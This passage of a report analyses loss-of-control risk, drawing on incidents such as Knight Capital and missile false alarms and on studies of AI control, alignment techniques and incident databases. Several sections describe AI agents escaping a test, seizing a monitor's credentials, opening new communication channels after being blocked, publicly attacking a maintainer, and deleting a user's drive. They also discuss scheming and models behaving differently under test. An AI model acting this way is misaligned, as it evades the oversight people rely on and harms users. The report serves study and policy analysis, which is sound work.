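response window = d × log₂(C/N)

The logarithm is the number of doublings needed to get from N to C. With one machine at the start, a capacity of 1,000 and a doubling every hour, the window is about ten hours.

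| Case | Response window |
|---|---|
| One machine at the start, capacity 1,000, doubling every hour | 10.0 hours |
| Capacity of 10,000 | 13.3 hours |
| Ten machines at the start | 6.6 hours |
| Doubling every two hours | 19.9 hours |
| Failure also halves the responders' capacity every five hours | 8.3 hours |

Ten times the capacity adds only 3.3 hours to the window, while halving the growth rate doubles it. In the last row, the capacity after t hours is 1,000 × 2^(−t/5), so the two curves meet when 1.2t is about 10.

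Responders have to detect the failure, decide what to do and finish doing it within the window. If these steps take six, two and four hours, they finish two hours too late. They could finish in time by detecting the failure a little over two hours sooner, or by more than quadrupling their capacity. The formula assumes steady doubling, which usually overstates how fast a failure spreads in its later stages, because it slows as fewer machines are left to reach.

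Some failures grow at a constant rate instead, so ten times the capacity gives about ten times as long. Knight's failure was probably closer to this pattern. By the end, the firm had unintentionally bought $3.5 billion of some shares and sold $3.15 billion of others, an average of about $150 million a minute. It had set a $2 million limit on the account where these positions collected, but had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. At that average rate, the account would have passed the limit in less than a second.

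No person could have reacted to that, but an automatic stop could have. If losses grew in proportion to the position, stopping at a $2 million position would have kept them to about $140,000. A limit that strict might also have stopped trading on ordinary days, because the account held positions from other business. Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'* reports Stuart Russell's warning that AI agents could cause loss-of-control events in financial markets too. If they did, people might have as little time to react as Knight's staff had.

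The time available to test a system before it goes into use also matters. *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire*, an opinion piece in The New Indian Express, says the UK AI Security Institute's pre-release testing period for new models has reportedly shrunk from five weeks to five days.

### Authority to stop

Knight's engineers knew within minutes that something was badly wrong, but the firm had given them no procedure for such an incident and no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. The SEC faulted Knight for the lack of guidance. The engineers tried to repair the program while it was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Those servers still had the old code, so they began to send unwanted orders too. Disconnecting the system before looking for the cause would have been crude, but it would have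 limited the loss.

An order to stop may not reach every part of an automated system, even when the person giving it has clear authority. The Eurasia Review article describes a hypothetical case in which a military officer suspends an AI system's power to redirect shipments. The main screen confirms the order, but the system had already handed part of the job to a second agent, which continues to send changes through another service. The article proposes testing whether operators, under realistic stress, can withdraw authority from every delegated process, confirm this from records the system doesn't control, and carry on essential work without the AI. It sets the deadline according to the task, which is sensible because an hour may be quick for a research cluster but far too slow for a weapon.

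#### Circuit breakers and 24 August 2015

A circuit breaker solves part of the authority problem because people decide beforehand when it should act. A five-second pause helped end the Flash Crash of 2010. Afterwards, American exchanges introduced pauses for individual shares. Trading in a share stops for five minutes if it can't continue within a set band around the share's average price over the previous five minutes.

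This rule had its first severe test on Monday 24 August 2015. Before the market opened, futures on the S&P 500 index had fallen 5 per cent, the most their rules allowed, according to the SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015). The worst trouble was in exchange-traded funds, which hold a collection of shares but trade like a single share. Normally, traders keep a fund's price close to the value of its holdings by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that other safeguards delayed the start of trading that morning in nearly half of the shares the funds held. Traders could no longer tell what many funds were worth, and prices plunged.

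The plunge set off 1,278 trading halts, 1,058 of them in 327 exchange-traded products, an average of more than three each. Novick, De Jesus and colleagues (2015), in *US Equity Market Structure*, count 773 halts at the upper limit and 505 at the lower one. Many of the halts therefore interrupted rising prices, including some that were recovering from the fall. Novick and colleagues work for BlackRock, which issues such products, but their two figures add up to the SEC's total of 1,278.

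Restarting trading was also a problem. Each halt was supposed to end with an auction that would find a fair price. *SEC Investor Advisory Committee meeting*, an account by the trade association SIFMA, reports that Eric Noll, the head of a brokerage, told the committee that professional traders often stayed out of these auctions. With few buyers and sellers, a fund could resume trading at a bad price and soon hit another limit.

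The halts can't explain everything. A fund that tracked the Nasdaq 100 index also swung wildly, although its shares had opened on time, and 80 per cent of exchange-traded products never halted. Prices might also have fallen further without the halts. But a pause in one part of a connected system can disturb the parts that rely on it, so the restart needs to be designed as carefully as the stop. The NYSE's *Strengthening U.S. equity* was one of several proposals for better rules. Other exchanges must now wait for a share's main exchange to reopen trading in it before they resume. In March 2020 a separate circuit breaker paused the whole American market on four days, and trading resumed each time.

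### When the response can't be undone

Investors can recover from an unnecessary trading halt, so it makes sense to let a machine order one within a second. A nuclear launch cannot be undone, and three false alarms from harmless computer faults during the Cold War could have led people to order one. Having time to check the alarms helped prevent that.

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, showed a huge Soviet missile strike. Data from a simulated attack had got into the live warning system. Fighter aircraft and the president's emergency command plane took off, though the president was not on board. Officers contacted the radar and satellite stations, none of which had detected a missile, and within minutes concluded that the warning was false.

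On 3 June 1980 a faulty computer chip made American displays show changing numbers of incoming missiles. Bomber crews started their engines, but the numbers differed between command posts, and again the sensors had detected nothing. The chip caused a second false alarm three days later. Scott Sagan covers both years' alarms in *The Limits of Safety*.

The Soviet case was more precarious. On 26 September 1983 a new satellite system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Ground radar could not detect missiles until they came over the horizon, so he had to decide before it could provide an independent check. He later told the *Washington Post* that nobody would start a war with only five missiles, and that he had not fully trusted the system. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected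 from clouds as launches.

In the false missile warnings of 1979 and 1980, the fault lay between the sensors and the screens, so officers could check the warnings by asking the sensor stations directly. A second screen fed by the same computer would have shown the same missiles. In 1983 the sensor itself was wrong, and the safeguard was Stanislav Petrov, an officer who had a separate reason to doubt it. Petrov did not control any missiles, so we can't know what his superiors would have done if he had reported a real attack.

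All three checks also needed time. An intercontinental missile took about half an hour to arrive, but one launched from a submarine near the coast could take about ten minutes. Faster automated decisions would have helped Knight, but here they would have removed the main protection. A reasonable rule is to automate stops that people can easily undo and to require independent confirmation for stops they can't.

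### Independent safeguards

Suppose a company has three safeguards, and each fails 10 per cent of the time. If they fail independently, all three fail together 0.1 per cent of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If every condition that defeats one also defeats the others, they all fail together 10 per cent of the time, and the second and third safeguards add no protection.

Even a small overlap in what causes safeguards to fail removes most of the benefit of having several. If a shared cause disables all three safeguards 1 per cent of the time, and their other failures are independent, the chance of a joint failure is about 1.07 per cent, more than ten times what it would be if all their failures were independent. Adding a fourth safeguard of the same kind lowers it only to about 1.01 per cent, because the shared cause disables that one too. The money would usually be better spent on a safeguard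 that fails for different reasons, even if it fails more often.

OpenAI had this kind of shared weakness in July 2026. The agents that took over one of its research clusters also obtained the credentials for the security tool meant to monitor the cluster, according to the New Indian Express article. A monitor adds no separate barrier if an attacker can take control of both it and the system it monitors in the same break-in.

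#### Do alignment techniques share weaknesses?

AI developers also use several training methods at once in the hope that one will work where another fails. Dung and Mai (2025) point out in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that if ten techniques each fail 10 per cent of the time and always fail together, they would protect people less well than a single technique that fails 1 per cent of the time.

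Dung and Mai compare seven techniques with seven conditions that might defeat them. Three of the techniques fit easily into the way companies already train models. In the first, people rate a model's answers and training reinforces the ones they like. In the second, another AI system does the rating, and in the third, a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model. All three are vulnerable to the same five conditions:

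- The model's abilities grow too far or too suddenly for its supervisor.
- It learns early in training to pretend that it shares its developers' goals.
- Further training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in general.
- Judging an answer turns out to be almost as hard as producing it.
- It behaves well in training but differently in new situations.

Combining these three methods may therefore give much less protection than their number suggests. Two other methods have more complementary weaknesses. In AI debate, two systems argue before a human judge, which could expose a model that is only pretending, but the two systems might collude against the judge. In representation engineering, researchers find and change the patterns inside a model that correspond to traits such as honesty. Collusion isn't a problem there, but a model that had learned early on to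 deceive might fool the researchers.

Dung and Mai conclude that this pair would prevent almost all the failures they consider. But they also find that both methods depend on good behaviour in training carrying over to new situations, which leaves an important gap. Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own, is the only one of the seven that avoids this problem. It would probably be less capable than ordinary models for some time, so companies would have little commercial reason to use it.

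Dung and Mai call their theoretical study highly exploratory. They judged whether a condition could defeat a technique but did not estimate how often it would, so nobody can calculate a joint failure rate from their results. They also left out monitoring and outside controls, which might fail for quite different reasons than training does. Still, a developer should have to explain why its safeguards are independent, because their number alone is very weak evidence of protection.

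### Working fallbacks

On 23 December 2015, hackers cut the power to about 225,000 customers of three electricity companies in Ukraine. They had been inside the companies' networks for months. They used stolen passwords to take over the control-room computers and open switches at dozens of substations. They also wiped computers and damaged the devices that carried commands to the substations, so the operators couldn't simply close the switches again from the control room. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by Robert Lee, Michael Assante and Tim Conway, describes the attack.

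Crews drove to the substations and closed the switches by hand. They restored power within about six hours, although the companies had to work with limited automation for months. This fallback worked because the attackers could not reach it. The switches had manual controls, the companies had people who could use them, and the crews could travel.

A more modern grid might have done worse. Kim Zetter reported in *Wired* in 2016 that many American control systems lacked such manual backups. Even a company that still has manual switches could lose this fallback if its staff have never worked one.

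A fallback also has limited capacity. If ten crews each need an hour per substation, they can restore 50 substations in five hours, but 500 would take them 50 hours. By then, batteries at telephone exchanges and fuel at hospitals might have run out. An organisation therefore needs to test its fallback against a failure as large as the one it expects. The Ukrainian companies would not have learned much from a successful drill at a single substation.

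### Intact means of rebuilding

A fallback keeps essential work going, but people eventually need to restore the original system or build a new one. The shipping company Maersk nearly lost the means to do so in June 2017, when the destructive program NotPetya spread from Ukrainian accounting software into company networks around the world.

Maersk had about 150 domain controllers, servers that record a network's users and what each may access. The servers continually copied changes to each other, so losing any one would hardly have mattered, but the company had no separate backup of them. NotPetya wiped all of them except one in Ghana, which a power cut had disconnected before the malware arrived. The connection from Ghana was too slow to send the data, so employees flew it to England, handing it over in Nigeria because nobody in the Ghana office had a British visa (Andy Greenberg, *Wired*,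 2018).

Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, later said the company had reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days. Staff meanwhile handled bookings without the usual systems, and Maersk shipped about 80 per cent of its normal volume. The company estimated its losses at up to $300 million.

The 150 copies protected Maersk well against a broken disk or a fire, but they shared a weakness because they were all on the same network. One copy survived by luck. Any organisation can get the same protection deliberately by keeping a recent copy disconnected from the network. That copy will be slightly out of date, and people should check it before relying on it, because a backup made after an intruder arrived may contain the intruder's program.

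Rebuilding takes people and money as well as data. According to the New Indian Express article, Hugging Face had to rebuild roughly a third of its infrastructure after the July attack. Rebuilding is easier when the rest of the infrastructure still works. Knight kept its software but had too little capital left, and investors put in $400 million within a week. It merged with another firm the following year. Knight also paid $12 million to settle the first case under the rule requiring brokers to control such risks (SEC, 2013).

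### Emergency plans for AI

Most of these recoveries relied on improvisation, and several researchers want governments and AI companies to prepare before a worse failure happens. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. Their report for the American research organisation RAND, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, also warns that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of substantial resources before anyone notices. They recommend shared criteria for detection, clear procedures for raising an alarm, regular exercises, and protected channels for employees to report problems.

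Some of this has started. California now requires developers to report certain incidents, and OpenAI says it has a procedure for pausing suspicious activity. In October 2026 three American government agencies, including the standards body NIST, published guidance on preparing for and responding to incidents in the training and evaluation of the most advanced AI. According to TechRadar, the guidance is meant mainly for organisations that train or evaluate such systems, although about half of the incidents disclosed since July had reached an outside party. The article also criticises the guidance for covering the monitoring of models, computers and networks but neglecting the accounts and access tokens through which agents act. The writer's company works in this area, but the criticism fits the facts, since the agents first got into Hugging Face through exposed credentials.

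#### Accidental and adversarial failures

Gruetzemacher proposes a plan for the period after control has failed, in which recovery begins only once responders have contained the system and removed the threat. He recommends different measures for accidental and adversarial failures. An accidental failure, such as many automated systems reacting to each other too fast for people to follow, should end when the connections between them are broken. Circuit breakers suit this well because they are quick and easy to reset. In an adversarial failure, a system deliberately works against human control and can adapt to a fixed rule, so he proposes increasingly drastic measures that people authorise one at a time, after checking what they are dealing with. These might begin with isolating particular machines, go on to shutting down parts of the internet or denying the system computing power, and in the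 extreme case include switching off electricity and factories.

The distinction is useful, but responders may not know which kind of failure they face. The agents in the Hugging Face attack found a new way to communicate after OpenAI closed the first, even though they weren't trying to escape human control for its own sake. Treating the attack as an accident would have left them free to adapt again. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification outside his framework, although the choice between his two sets of measures depends on them. He also counts gradual disempowerment as accidental, but it is hard to see what limit could trigger a circuit breaker when the change takes decades and every step looks profitable.

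#### The harm done by large shutdowns

The most drastic measures could kill many people. Gruetzemacher accepts that shutting down power could cut off life-support equipment and supplies on an enormous scale. He cites a RAND analysis that lists a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, which would damage electronics across a huge area, as one option for stopping a worldwide loss of control. The pulse might stop an AI system, but it would also destroy much of what people would need to rebuild.

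A simple comparison shows when a shutdown would be worth its cost. Let p be the chance that a failure becomes lasting if nobody orders the shutdown, L the loss in that case, e the chance that the shutdown works, and S the harm it does. Ordering it makes sense when

p × e × L > S

Suppose, for illustration, that shutting down a country's networks for a week costs $50 billion and a lasting loss of control would cost $5 trillion. If the shutdown is certain to work, the government should order it once the probability of a lasting loss of control without it is above 1 per cent. If the shutdown has only an even chance of working, the threshold rises to 2 per cent.

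Gruetzemacher argues that governments should reduce S, the cost of a shutdown, in advance, for example by protecting supplies of food and medicine and adding spare capacity to the power system. If that cut S to $10 billion, the threshold would fall from 1 to 0.2 per cent. The government could then act on weaker evidence, and therefore sooner, which may be worth more than extra capacity when a failure is doubling every hour. But 499 out of 500 shutdowns ordered at a threshold of 0.2 per cent would be unnecessary, and after a few of those the public might refuse another.

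These preparations would also help in a war, a pandemic or an ordinary cyberattack. Gruetzemacher adds that they might deter an AI system from attempting a takeover by making success less certain. Deterrence could only work on a system that weighed its chances over the long term, and agents trying to get a high test score probably wouldn't do that.

#### Limiting what a system can reach

Stix and colleagues put more weight on avoiding the emergency. They suggest that before deploying an AI system, organisations examine the setting it will work in, the resources it could use there, and the actions it is permitted to take. For example, an agent that schedules repairs at a power company needs to read maintenance records but not to operate switches. If it malfunctions without access to the switches, the result is a bad schedule, which people have time to correct.

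They also call for broad emergency plans that are easy to put into effect, because they expect ordinary malfunctions to continue even if researchers learn to give AI systems the right goals. Limiting access takes little effort and doesn't require anyone to predict how a model will behave. But it becomes harder as companies find it profitable to give agents more to do, and it works only if the agents can't get around the limits.

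| Condition | Already in use | Only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Early detection | Monitoring by AI companies; some legal duties to report incidents | Common warning levels and detection criteria |
| Enough time | Automatic price limits and trading pauses | Similar limits on large groups of interacting AI systems |
| Authority to stop | OpenAI's procedure for pausing suspicious activity; American guidance for developers | Agreed thresholds for a government emergency response |
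| Independent safeguards | Separate sensors for missile warnings; some outside evaluators at AI companies | Alignment techniques chosen for their different weaknesses |
| Working fallbacks | Manual controls on some power grids | Proof that operators can do essential work without AI |
| Means of rebuilding | Offline backups at some organisations | Food, medicine and power systems that could withstand a large shutdown |

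The measures already in use mostly protect a single company, market or power grid. Stopping a failure that crossed several countries would require someone with the authority to act in all of them, and Gruetzemacher's plan depends on international coordination that governments have not yet arranged. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for discussing AI incidents, which could at least help them warn each other sooner.

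## What past failures can show about the risk

No documented failure of an automated system has caused a whole society to permanently lose control of its own affairs. Power came back, markets reopened, and technicians found ways around the broken systems. This record is the best evidence sceptics have, and anyone who thinks a lasting loss of control is likely has to explain it. Its strength depends on how many of those failures could have ended in a lasting loss of control.

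### The rule of three

Statisticians use the rule of three to put an upper limit on a risk when the bad outcome has never happened. Suppose each of n independent trials has the same chance p of disaster. The chance of getting through all of them without one is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that still gives a clean record at least a 5 per cent chance satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

When p is small, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−np). The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so p is about 3/n. For example, if nobody dies in a drug trial with 300 patients, the 95 per cent upper bound on the risk of death is about 1 per cent.

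None of the 22 incidents in Bouke's audit led to a lasting loss of control, which puts the upper bound on the risk per incident at about 13 per cent. If one such incident in ten ended in permanent loss of control, the chance that none of the 22 would do so is still about 10 per cent (0.9^22). These cases therefore can't rule out a risk that high, though hardly anyone thinks it is.

A longer list of incidents lowers the bound on the risk per incident, but however finely one divides a period without disasters into incidents, the rule still allows an average of three disasters in the next period with as many incidents. The Loss of Control Observatory, a British project that collects reports from social media, had counted more than 1,600 incidents in 2026 by August, according to Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026). That lowers the bound to about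 0.2 per cent per incident, but another 1,600 incidents at that rate would produce about three disasters on average.

An incident also counts as a trial only if it could have ended in disaster. Most of the agents in Bouke's audit were in tests and ran nothing that a society depends on. If only two of the 22 incidents could have escalated to a lasting loss, the exact bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/2), or 78 per cent. If none could have, the record sets no bound. It is reassuring that those agents had no route to lasting control, but that reassurance comes from knowing how the systems worked and does not depend on the number of incidents.

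The record is much stronger for ordinary automation. Power grids, trading programs and accounting systems have failed thousands of times, often while people depended on them heavily, and people eventually fixed them. This is good evidence that people can correct failures in machines that do not resist repair.

### When the risk itself changes

The rule of three assumes that p stays the same. Suppose instead that the yearly risk of a lasting loss starts at 0.01 per cent and doubles every year. The chance of getting through the first ten years without such a loss is still 90 per cent, but the eleventh year carries as much risk as the first ten combined.

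Insurers usually offer limited cover for a new risk and extend it as they collect data on losses. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, argue that this won't work for AI agents, because the length of the tasks agents can complete doubles about every four months and old data soon stop being useful. They also think the worst incidents are becoming more severe, from a chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025. A few examples don't establish a trend, especially since far more people now use chatbots and lawsuits take time. The lead author also works for a company that insures AI.

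Changing conditions make alarming forecasts unreliable too. Many of the 2026 incidents came from exposed credentials and test environments with accidental internet access, which companies can fix. Defenders also get better AI tools. But a fault in a hospital's software could become harder to reverse if the hospital dismissed the staff who knew how to work without it. A trend in past failures doesn't show which of these changes will matter most.

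### What the incident databases count

The Observatory belongs to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and the UK AI Security Institute funded its development. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) explains how the Observatory finds cases. The search covered scheming, which the paper defines as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, and related behaviour such as ignoring an instruction.

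The researchers searched X, formerly Twitter, for posts that mentioned AI, used words suggesting scheming or alarm, and included an image or a link to a chat. The search returned 3.39 million posts from October 2025 to March 2026. A cheap language model discarded all but 183,420 of them. A better one, Claude Opus 4.6, then scored the strength of the evidence in each remaining post from 0 to 9. Of these, 895 scored at least 5, and removing duplicates left 698 incidents.

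Almost three quarters of these incidents scored 5. A score of 5 means that the post contains clear evidence and scheming-related behaviour is the more likely explanation, but the evidence may be incomplete, the behaviour minor or the source doubtful. Only one incident scored 8, and none scored 9. In the incident that scored 8, a volunteer rejected code that an AI agent had submitted to matplotlib, a widely used programming library, and the agent published a blog post attacking him.

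Most of the harm was small or easy to undo. Exceptions included a coding agent that misunderstood a request to clear a cache and deleted a user's entire drive, including years of photographs. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that misunderstandings may explain the most damaging cases better than scheming does. In this report's terms, all of these are contained failures, although the Observatory's name suggests otherwise.

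#### Why the count rose

The monthly count rose from 65 to 319, almost fivefold. Posts that passed the first screening increased only 1.7-fold, and negative posts about AI in general 1.3-fold, so more talk about AI doesn't fully explain the increase. But companies released several new agents during those months. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say wider use, more capable models, changes in reporting and a greater tendency to misbehave could each have contributed.

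Separating these explanations requires knowing how often people used the agents. If, for example, people gave agents one million tasks in the first month and ten million in the last, the rate would have fallen from 65 to 32 incidents per million tasks even as the count rose fivefold. The Observatory has no usage figures, and only AI companies could supply most of them.

Extrapolating from that growth would have been risky. Four more months of it would have meant more than 1,500 incidents a month by early July, but the July total was a little over 300, and June's was about half that. Hindustan Times quotes the centre's figures of 10.5 incidents a day at the March peak and 11.3 a day in the 30 days to 7 August. If the centre counted incidents the same way in both periods, the daily rate barely rose between the two peaks.

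The Observatory also misses a great deal, because it records behaviour only if someone notices it, recognises that it matters and posts it on X. Software developers are probably over-represented as a result. Many companies forbid their staff to share such material, and a system that successfully concealed its actions would not appear at all.

#### News reports as data

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that finds AI incidents in news reports. An incident must have caused harm, such as an injury, damage to property or a disruption of critical infrastructure. The monitor also records hazards, which could lead to harm. One of its hazard entries is an article in which experts proposed limits on AI in nuclear command, although nothing had gone wrong (OECD, 2025).

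The OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) is an entry in its monitor based on a news story about the Observatory's July count, so more than 300 cases in one database appear as a single case in another. AI wrote the entry's summary, and the OECD warns against treating the monitor's contents as its official view. A burst of press coverage can raise this kind of count even if AI systems behave no worse than before.

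| Source | What it counts | Where it finds cases | Requires actual harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observatory | Apparent scheming and related behaviour in real use | Posts on X | No |
| OECD monitor | Incidents and hazards | News reports | Only for incidents |
| AI Incident Database | Alleged harm or near harm | Public submissions, mostly of news reports | No |
| Bouke's audit | Agents acting, or trying to act, outside their authorised scope | Reports by developers and public bodies | No |

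The databases also have no agreed way to count incidents. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether repeated occurrences of one failure count as one incident or many. The Hugging Face attack could count as one incident or about 700, and the rule of three would give very different bounds for the two counts.

A rising share of serious cases would be better evidence of danger than a rising number of cases. Profile (2026), a Russian magazine, reports that this share is rising in the Observatory's data but gives no figures.

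### Small losses and very large ones

We might learn little about the largest failures even from a complete count of small ones. One disaster can easily cause ten thousand times as much loss as a typical one, whereas nobody is even ten times as tall as the average person. Such losses are heavy-tailed, which means that very large events are rare but account for much of the total.

A simple model of a heavy tail is the Pareto distribution. Among failures that cost at least x₀, the share that cost more than x is

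(x₀/x)^α

A smaller α makes very large losses more common. If α is 1, then out of 1,000 failures that each cost at least $1 million, about 100 cost more than $10 million, ten cost more than $100 million and one costs more than $1 billion. One failure in a million costs more than $1 trillion.

That last figure is very sensitive to α. Because α is estimated from only 22 failures, its standard error is about α/√22, or 0.21 if the estimate is 1, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 1.4. If α is 0.6, one failure in 4,000 costs more than a trillion dollars, but if it is 1.4, only one in 250 million does. The frequency of the largest losses may therefore be almost completely uncertain even when the data predict ordinary losses well.

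The calculation also assumes that large failures arise in the same way as small ones. Seismologists can assume this with some confidence because small and large earthquakes both come from slipping faults. But a lasting loss of control would require something small failures usually lack, such as a system that keeps undoing repairs. The distribution of costs also describes how severe failures are, which doesn't directly show how long they last.

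Dependence on a few suppliers makes a record with few or no losses even harder to interpret. Trout and colleagues report that three companies' models account for more than 80 per cent of deployments. Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1 per cent chance each year of losing $1 million to an AI fault. If the faults are independent, an insurer sees about ten losses a year and soon learns the risk. If they all come from one shared defect, the insurer sees no losses in most years and a billion-dollar loss about once a century. The average yearly loss is $10 million in both cases, but with the shared defect there is a 60 per cent chance that 50 years of records contain no losses.

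### Disasters that leave nobody to record them

*Anthropic Shadow* (2010), by Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, argues that people may underestimate the risk of extinction because they cannot find their own species' extinction in the record of the past, even if such disasters are common.

Imagine 100 planets with intelligent life, each with a 50 per cent chance of a certain disaster. Only one planet in ten that suffers the disaster keeps its observers. Fifty planets escape it and five survive it, so 55 still have someone to study the past. Only five of those 55, or 9 per cent, find the disaster in their records, although the real risk was 50 per cent. If p is the chance of the disaster and s the chance that observers survive it, the share who find it is

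ps/(1 − p + ps)

The deadlier the disaster, the further this share falls below p. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom thought the effect could distort estimates of risks such as asteroid impacts and very large volcanic eruptions.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas disagrees in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). He rejects the comparison with ordinary survivorship bias, in which a researcher studies only the survivors. An important point in his favour is that our survival is itself evidence for low risk.

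For example, suppose our planet's risk is equally likely to be 50 or 5 per cent. The chance of surviving with a clean record is 50 per cent on a high-risk planet and 95 per cent on a low-risk one. If we are alive and have a clean record, we should therefore lower our probability of high risk from 50 to about 34 per cent (50/145). Someone who takes survival for granted and considers only the record would lower it only to 48 per cent. The shadow appears only if we ignore that high-risk planets are less likely to have survivors.

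Survival seems to count as evidence, even though we could never have observed the alternative. The philosopher John Leslie gives the example of a prisoner facing a firing squad. If every marksman misses, the prisoner would be right to suspect that they missed on purpose, even though he could not have observed his own death. Philosophers still dispute how to treat one's own existence as evidence, but Thomas's argument seems stronger here.

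The problem applies much less to disempowerment, which would leave billions of people alive to record it. Ordinary gaps in the evidence matter more here. Databases contain failures that somebody noticed and was willing to report, so they can omit a breach that is still hidden or a slow transfer of authority that never looks like an incident. The people who control the records may also benefit from the failure, as the Post Office did while it defended Horizon.

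### Normal technology or a new kind of opponent

Some researchers think AI will follow the historical pattern of correctable failures, and others expect it to break that pattern. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend the first view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Their "normal" technologies include ones as important as electricity and the internet.

They distinguish progress in AI methods from building useful products and from people adopting those products. Adoption is slow because organisations have to change how they work, and it is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Factories, for example, took decades to reorganise around electric motors. Slow adoption gives people time to find faults while the stakes are still low.

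Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish what a system can do from the power people give it. A company would not hand its most important decisions to a system that hadn't proved reliable on less important ones. They recommend monitoring, restricted permissions and automatic fail-safes, so that safety doesn't depend on giving a model the right goals. Since nobody can foresee every harm, they favour resilience, which is the ability to limit damage and recover from it whatever the cause.

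Stuart Russell thinks this record is a poor guide because past machines had no incentive to stay on. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he argues that a machine with a fixed objective has an incentive to prevent people from switching it off, since it can't achieve the objective while off.

"The Off-Switch Game", by Russell and his colleagues, shows why a machine's uncertainty could help people keep control of it. Suppose an action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10 to a person, and only the person knows which. A machine that shares the person's interests expects 0 if it acts at once, but 5 if it lets the person decide, because the person will permit the good action and stop the bad one. A machine that is certain the action is worth +10 gains nothing by asking, and might expect to lose if the person could make a mistake. Russell therefore wants machines to remain uncertain about what people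 want.

Hindustan Times reports that a speaker at a conference in November 2026 asked: "How do we retain power forever over entities far more powerful than ourselves?" Having to keep control forever makes the task much harder, because a 1 per cent yearly risk of permanent loss becomes about 63 per cent over a century. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. That figure is his personal judgment about where the technology is heading, and it could not be calculated from a count of past incidents.

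#### Where the two views part

One disagreement is about how much past failures can show about opponents that adapt. Hackers and fraudsters already adapt, and the Conficker Working Group largely contained a worm whose author kept changing it. But that author was a person with no great advantage in ability over the defenders, while Russell is concerned with machines far more capable than people. Whether such machines would gain a decisive lead depends partly on how well other AI systems could help the defenders.

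Another question is whether a system can do great harm before people adopt it widely. The Hugging Face attack is evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor on this point, because the agents reached another company's servers from inside a test. Slow adoption still limits what an agent can do after such an escape, because breaking into a server doesn't by itself give it control of a country's payments or army.

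The most important disagreement may be about what a trial period can reveal. Unlike an ordinary machine, an AI system may recognise a test and behave differently in it. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found cases where a model mistook real use for a test and changed its answers. They found no cases of models deliberately hiding their abilities or pretending to share their developers' goals, though they consider those behaviours specific to tests and training. Slow adoption is a strong protection if trials remain informative, but it may only delay the problem if a capable system can conceal its faults until people depend on it.

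### What expert panels agree on

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February before the summer's incidents, concluded that current systems lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control but were improving in relevant areas. It also found that experts disagreed widely about how likely a loss of control was. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, and 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the European Union each nominated someone to its advisory panel.

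The United Nations' 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report* (2026) on 1 July, also before the Hugging Face attack. Co-chair Maria Ressa said the panel had included only findings with broad scientific support, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). One finding was that "there are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions", as quoted in The Citizen's *UN report highlights opportunities, risks and governance dilemmas of AI*. Both Russell and the sceptics could accept this, because the lack of a guarantee is little indication of how large the risk is.

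The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI went further in September with a brief on the attack, which it announced in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). Yoshua Bengio, the other chair, said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had all come together in a real system. The panel's immediate lesson was that people had neglected basic cybersecurity, which fits the normal-technology view. It was more concerned that current training can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal what they do, which is closer to Russell's view. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it also does not treat uncertainty as evidence that people will stay in control.

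IST placed the summer's incidents at Level 2 on its warning scale because several worrying behaviours, including deception and acquiring resources without authorisation, had appeared together. The World Internet Conference, whose November report came mainly from Chinese institutions, considers crime, false information and failures of critical systems more pressing than loss of control. It says the conditions that could trigger a catastrophic loss of control "remain insufficiently understood".

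Bengio chairs one of the two international panels and co-chairs the other, so their agreement is less independent than it looks. Neither panel gives a probability that could settle the dispute between Russell and the sceptics. The UN panel's first full report is due in 2027, but the panel warns in its preliminary report that evidence may arrive too late to guide the most important decisions.
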